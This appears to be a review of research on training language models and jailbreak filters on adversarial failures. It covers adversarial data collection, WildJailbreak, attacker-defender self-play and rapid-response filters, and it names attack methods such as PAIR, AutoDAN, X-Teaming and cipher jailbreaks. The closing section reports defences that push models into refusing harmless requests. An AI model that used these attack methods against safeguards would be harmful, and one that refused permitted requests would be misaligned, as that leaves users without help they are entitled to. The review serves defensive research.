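On new questions of the kind it had failed, RoBERTa gained 18.9 points from training on its own failures and 17.8 from training on BiDAF's. On questions BERT had failed, it scored slightly higher after training on BiDAF's failures (48.8) than after training on its own (47.9). Chance can't explain gains this large. A model fails some questions only by bad luck, so retraining alone could raise its score. But when the researchers retrained RoBERTa on the full set of ordinary questions from a new random start, it still scored only 26.7 on the questions the first copy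 had failed.

Training on BiDAF's failures helped only the stronger models and made BiDAF itself worse. BiDAF then scored 11.6 on new questions of the same kind, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary questions, and its score on ordinary questions fell from 54.3 to 20.9.

Some weaknesses seemed specific to one model. When Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on all the data together, each model did better than the other on the questions the other had originally answered incorrectly. The loss on ordinary questions disappeared when the researchers trained on the hard questions together with the full ordinary set.

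### Whether the failures themselves matter

These gains might come from the model's failures, or from the more demanding questions that people write when they try to defeat a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues separated these explanations in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, or ordinary questions with no model involved. They then trained RoBERTa, which none of the workers had tried to fool, on sets of about 11,300 questions about the same passages.

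| RoBERTa's training questions | New questions that fooled BERT | New ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 71.2 | 84.8 |
| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 69.8 | 87.8 |
| Ordinary | 65.3 | 88.9 |

Training on questions that had fooled BERT gave RoBERTa a 5.9-point advantage over training on ordinary questions. Of those points, 4.5 came from questions that workers had written to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. BERT's actual failures added only 1.4 points and lowered RoBERTa's score on ordinary questions by 3 points. If the same holds for jailbreaks, a team should keep failed attempts as well as successful ones.

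Kaushik and colleagues also tested the models on 12 question-answering data sets from other sources. Models trained on questions written to fool a model usually did worse on these data sets than models trained on ordinary questions. Training on one model's failures helped a new model answer other questions of the same kind, but didn't make it better at answering questions in general.

### Repeated rounds

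One round of collecting a model's failures may not be enough, since people can find new weaknesses after the model has learned from the old ones. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write text to trick a hate-speech detector over four rounds, and retrained the detector between rounds. The scores in the table combine performance on hateful and harmless text. About half of each test came from annotators who had written none of the training data.

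| Detector's training data | Entries that tricked it | Score on round 3 test | Score on round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older public data sets | 54.7% (round 1) | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Plus round 1 | 34.3% (round 2) | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 27.8% (round 3) | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 27.7% (round 4) | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The error rate fell by half over the first three rounds and then stopped falling. The annotators were becoming more skilled, so the figures probably understate the detector's improvement.

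Training on one round of failures can fix those failures without protecting the model against later attacks. Training on the first round raised the detector's score on that round's own test from 44.8 to 90.2, but did not improve its scores on the attacks from rounds 3 and 4. The second round's data helped far more. Half of that data consisted of small edits that changed the correct label, for example by replacing the group under attack with the local council, so the detector could no longer rely on single words. Later tests also contained such edits, which may account for some of the gain.

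On HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test cases, accuracy rose from 60% to 95%. Vidgen and colleagues warn that this test may not be fully independent, because in round 2 they had given annotators a list of known weaknesses similar to those HateCheck covers. The tests used new attacks, but every detector was the same kind of model, a RoBERTa. HateCheck isn't a sample of ordinary posts, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work on a real website.

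Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, collected training data over 20 rounds. Workers read one of ten passages and wrote statements that either followed from it or didn't. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. The final test used about 1,000 statements that experts wrote about the same passages without trying to fool any model.

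Ordinary statements were the best training data for the first four rounds, so a team that stopped after three would have concluded that attacking the model was a waste of money. After 20 rounds, the data from the group with the updated model was best. Training on it gave 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data, though each example cost about twice as much to collect.

Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a model that had played no part in collecting the data. It scored 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the data from the fixed model and 85.8% with the data from the updated one. It made 16% fewer errors with the updated model's data than with ordinary data, so it got a good part of RoBERTa's benefit, but not all of it. On two outside test sets, none of the three kinds of data noticeably improved RoBERTa. The gains therefore held for new statements and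 for a new model, but only on familiar passages.

### Jailbreaks from other models

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes an early attempt to give all developers a large set of jailbreaks for training. The leading companies kept theirs private at the time. The researchers searched logs of real chatbot conversations and kept about 16,850 prompts that got harmful answers from Tulu 2 7B, a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 identified the tactics in these prompts, and the tactics fell into about 5,700 groups. Language models then combined the tactics into new attacks.

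The resulting collection, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with responses. It contains plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that resemble each of these. Models trained on more of it became steadily safer without losing general ability. Training on plain requests alone also improved resistance to jailbreaks, which is some evidence that training can protect against a kind of prompt missing from the training data. A mixture of plain requests and jailbreaks worked best.

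This is weaker evidence about a new model. The researchers mixed WildJailbreak with the general instructions used to train the Tulu 2 models, so the trained models were probably closely related to the one that had supplied the failures. The benefit may also come from the number and variety of the attacks rather than from Tulu's failures on the original prompts, as in the question-answering study by Kaushik and colleagues.

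### Training an attacker and a defender together

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that a fixed set of attacks leaves the defender behind. Once a model has learned to resist the set, it has little more to learn from it, while attackers move on. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both sides:

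1. The model receives a harmful or harmless request and, as attacker, rewrites it. A harmful request should become harder to recognize, and a harmless one should look suspicious.
2. The same model, as defender, answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A judge model labels the prompt and the answer. The attacker wins if the defender gives harmful help or refuses a harmless request.
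4. Training strengthens whatever worked for each side, and the next round begins.

The method is based on a theorem about a simpler game, in which the defender tries to maximize a reward *r* and the attacker tries to minimize it. A plain refusal always earns 0, and a negative reward means an unsafe answer. At an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely.

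If some prompt still had a negative expected reward at equilibrium, the attacker could send only that prompt, so the defender's average reward would already have to be at least that low. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything and earning 0, so this would not be an equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't establish how close real training gets to an equilibrium. "Safely" also means that the judge rates the response as safe, so the guarantee doesn't cover the judge's mistakes. A model that refused everything would also meet the guarantee.

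Liu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen 2.5 14B by self-play and another as a defender against fixed data. They also trained both versions on ordinary helpful answers to preserve conversational quality.

| | Original model | Fixed data | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
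| Successful attacks, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play was better on three of the four sets of attacks, but the fixed data achieved between about half and all of the same improvement. The training prompts came from WildJailbreak, not from Qwen's own failures, so the fixed-data results are evidence that training on prompts collected elsewhere can protect a model. These results only partly support the claim that fixed sets leave defenders behind.

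The comparison also doesn't show that the attacker has to keep adapting during training, because self-play produced additional, more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks. A fairer comparison would train a defender on a saved copy of all the attacks from a self-play run. Training a second model on that copy would also show whether attacks from one model's self-play can protect another.

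The researchers tested three attack methods that had played no part in training. On the 14B model, the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly revises a prompt, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and that of AutoDAN fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several messages, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. These tests compared the self-play models only with the originals, so they don't show whether self-play works better than training on fixed data against new methods. They also don't show whether training on one model's failures protects another, because each model's self-play was used to protect only that model.

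### A filter trained on one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly train a separate filter to block them, instead of retraining the model. The researchers tested this with six attack strategies on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each strategy, the defender saw as few as one successful example. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations that kept the example's style but asked for something else, and the researchers trained the filter on these together with ordinary user prompts.

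With one example per strategy, the filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as a cipher attack with a different code. Across both kinds of test, the average success rate was about 12% when the filter trained only on copies of the original examples, and 1.3% when it trained on the full set of imitations. A very small hard-case set can therefore be useful if it contains an example of each strategy and the team can generate many imitations of each example.

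Peng and colleagues tested only unseen variants of known strategies. A developer using this method has to wait for someone to succeed with each new strategy. The researchers acknowledge that this may be unacceptable when a single harmful answer could do great damage.

The filter reads only the prompt, so it will block a known strategy whether or not the model behind it is vulnerable. A company can therefore put the filter in front of any model, including one released later, but attacks on the new model may use other strategies.

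### Moving a defence to other models

A company with many models would prefer to develop a defence on a few of them and copy it to the rest. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested this on a collection of 79 models. Their defence was a single example of an attack and a refusal, placed before every prompt. For each of 23 development models, they tried 220 such examples and kept the one that worked best. They then tested each of the chosen examples on 30 target models.

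To measure how similarly two models behave, they sent both the same *m* prompts and converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the resulting tables of numbers, the distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert.$$

Unlike Angell and colleagues' measure, this one requires no access to a model's internal representations. Defences worked less well on targets further from the model they came from, which supports the view that similar models share weaknesses. But the effect was small. A defence from the nearest development model beat one from a development model by the same company by only about 2 percentage points. Defences from a random development model, or from one by the same company, were statistically no better than a random example, so nearly all the protection evidently came from showing the model a refusal of any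 kind.

Helm and colleagues tested new target models, but with attacks from the same collection they had used to choose the defences. Their judge counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of 30 refusal phrases. When a defence gave the model a refusal to copy, a model that repeated the phrase and then answered anyway would count as safe. The results also may not hold for defences that change a model's weights. Liu and colleagues found that circuit breakers, which had protected a version of Llama 3 8B well in the *Jailbreak Distillation* tests, barely helped Qwen 2.5 7B. Its failure rate on the WildGuardTest attacks was 29.7% with the defence and 30.3% without it.

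Another approach uses a weaker model's failures to catch jailbreaks before they reach a larger model. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) first send each prompt to one or more very small models. An existing safety filter then checks the prompt together with the small models' answers. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average compared with using the same filter on the prompt alone, while accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%.

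The results behind these averages vary widely between cases. The method needs no further training, and it benefits because attacks that break robust models tend to break weaker ones too. It would probably do worse on ciphers, which a very small model can't decode. Cai and colleagues tested it with three large models and established attack methods, so the results don't show how it handles new attack methods.

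### Needless refusals and surface patterns

The easiest way for a model to resist attacks is to refuse more, and training on failures can make it do so. After one round of training, the detector that Vidgen and colleagues built correctly classified 91% of HateCheck's hateful examples but only 67% of its harmless ones, which was worse on harmless text than before that round. Further rounds raised accuracy on the harmless examples to 93% in the last detector.

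Self-play also made models answer fewer harmless prompts, though the drop was small for the 14B Qwen model. After self-play, Llama 3.1 8B answered 93.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts when it could reason privately before answering, but only 52.8% when it couldn't. Liu and colleagues also tested LLM-LAT, a defence that trains a model against disturbances to its internal representations. It stopped nearly all harmful answers, but it reduced the share of XSTest's harmless questions that Llama answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

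A model can also learn what an attack looks like instead of what makes it harmful. In the second round of the hate-speech project, some annotators kept reusing one sentence and changing only the name of the group. The detector learned these templates easily, but its scores dropped substantially on text from annotators whose work it hadn't trained on. The researchers banned templates in later rounds.

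The rapid-response filter may have a similar weakness. The attacks it was trained on imitate an example's style but vary the harmful request, while its harmless training prompts are everyday messages to chatbots. The filter could therefore tell the two apart by style alone. Its performance on altered attacks shows that it learned more than exact wording, and it handled those attacks better than a defence based on fixed text patterns. Peng and colleagues set its threshold so that it would refuse no more ordinary prompts than the original system did. But ordinary prompts seldom look like jailbreaks, so this check would not detect a filter that blocks every encoded message, including harmless ones.

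WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes help remedy this, and *WildTeaming at Scale* found that models needed them to avoid refusing too much. A team that trains on its thousand old prompts can write harmless requests in the same styles, train on some of them and keep the rest for testing. If the new model refuses the test requests, it has probably learned to recognize the attacks' style rather than their harm.
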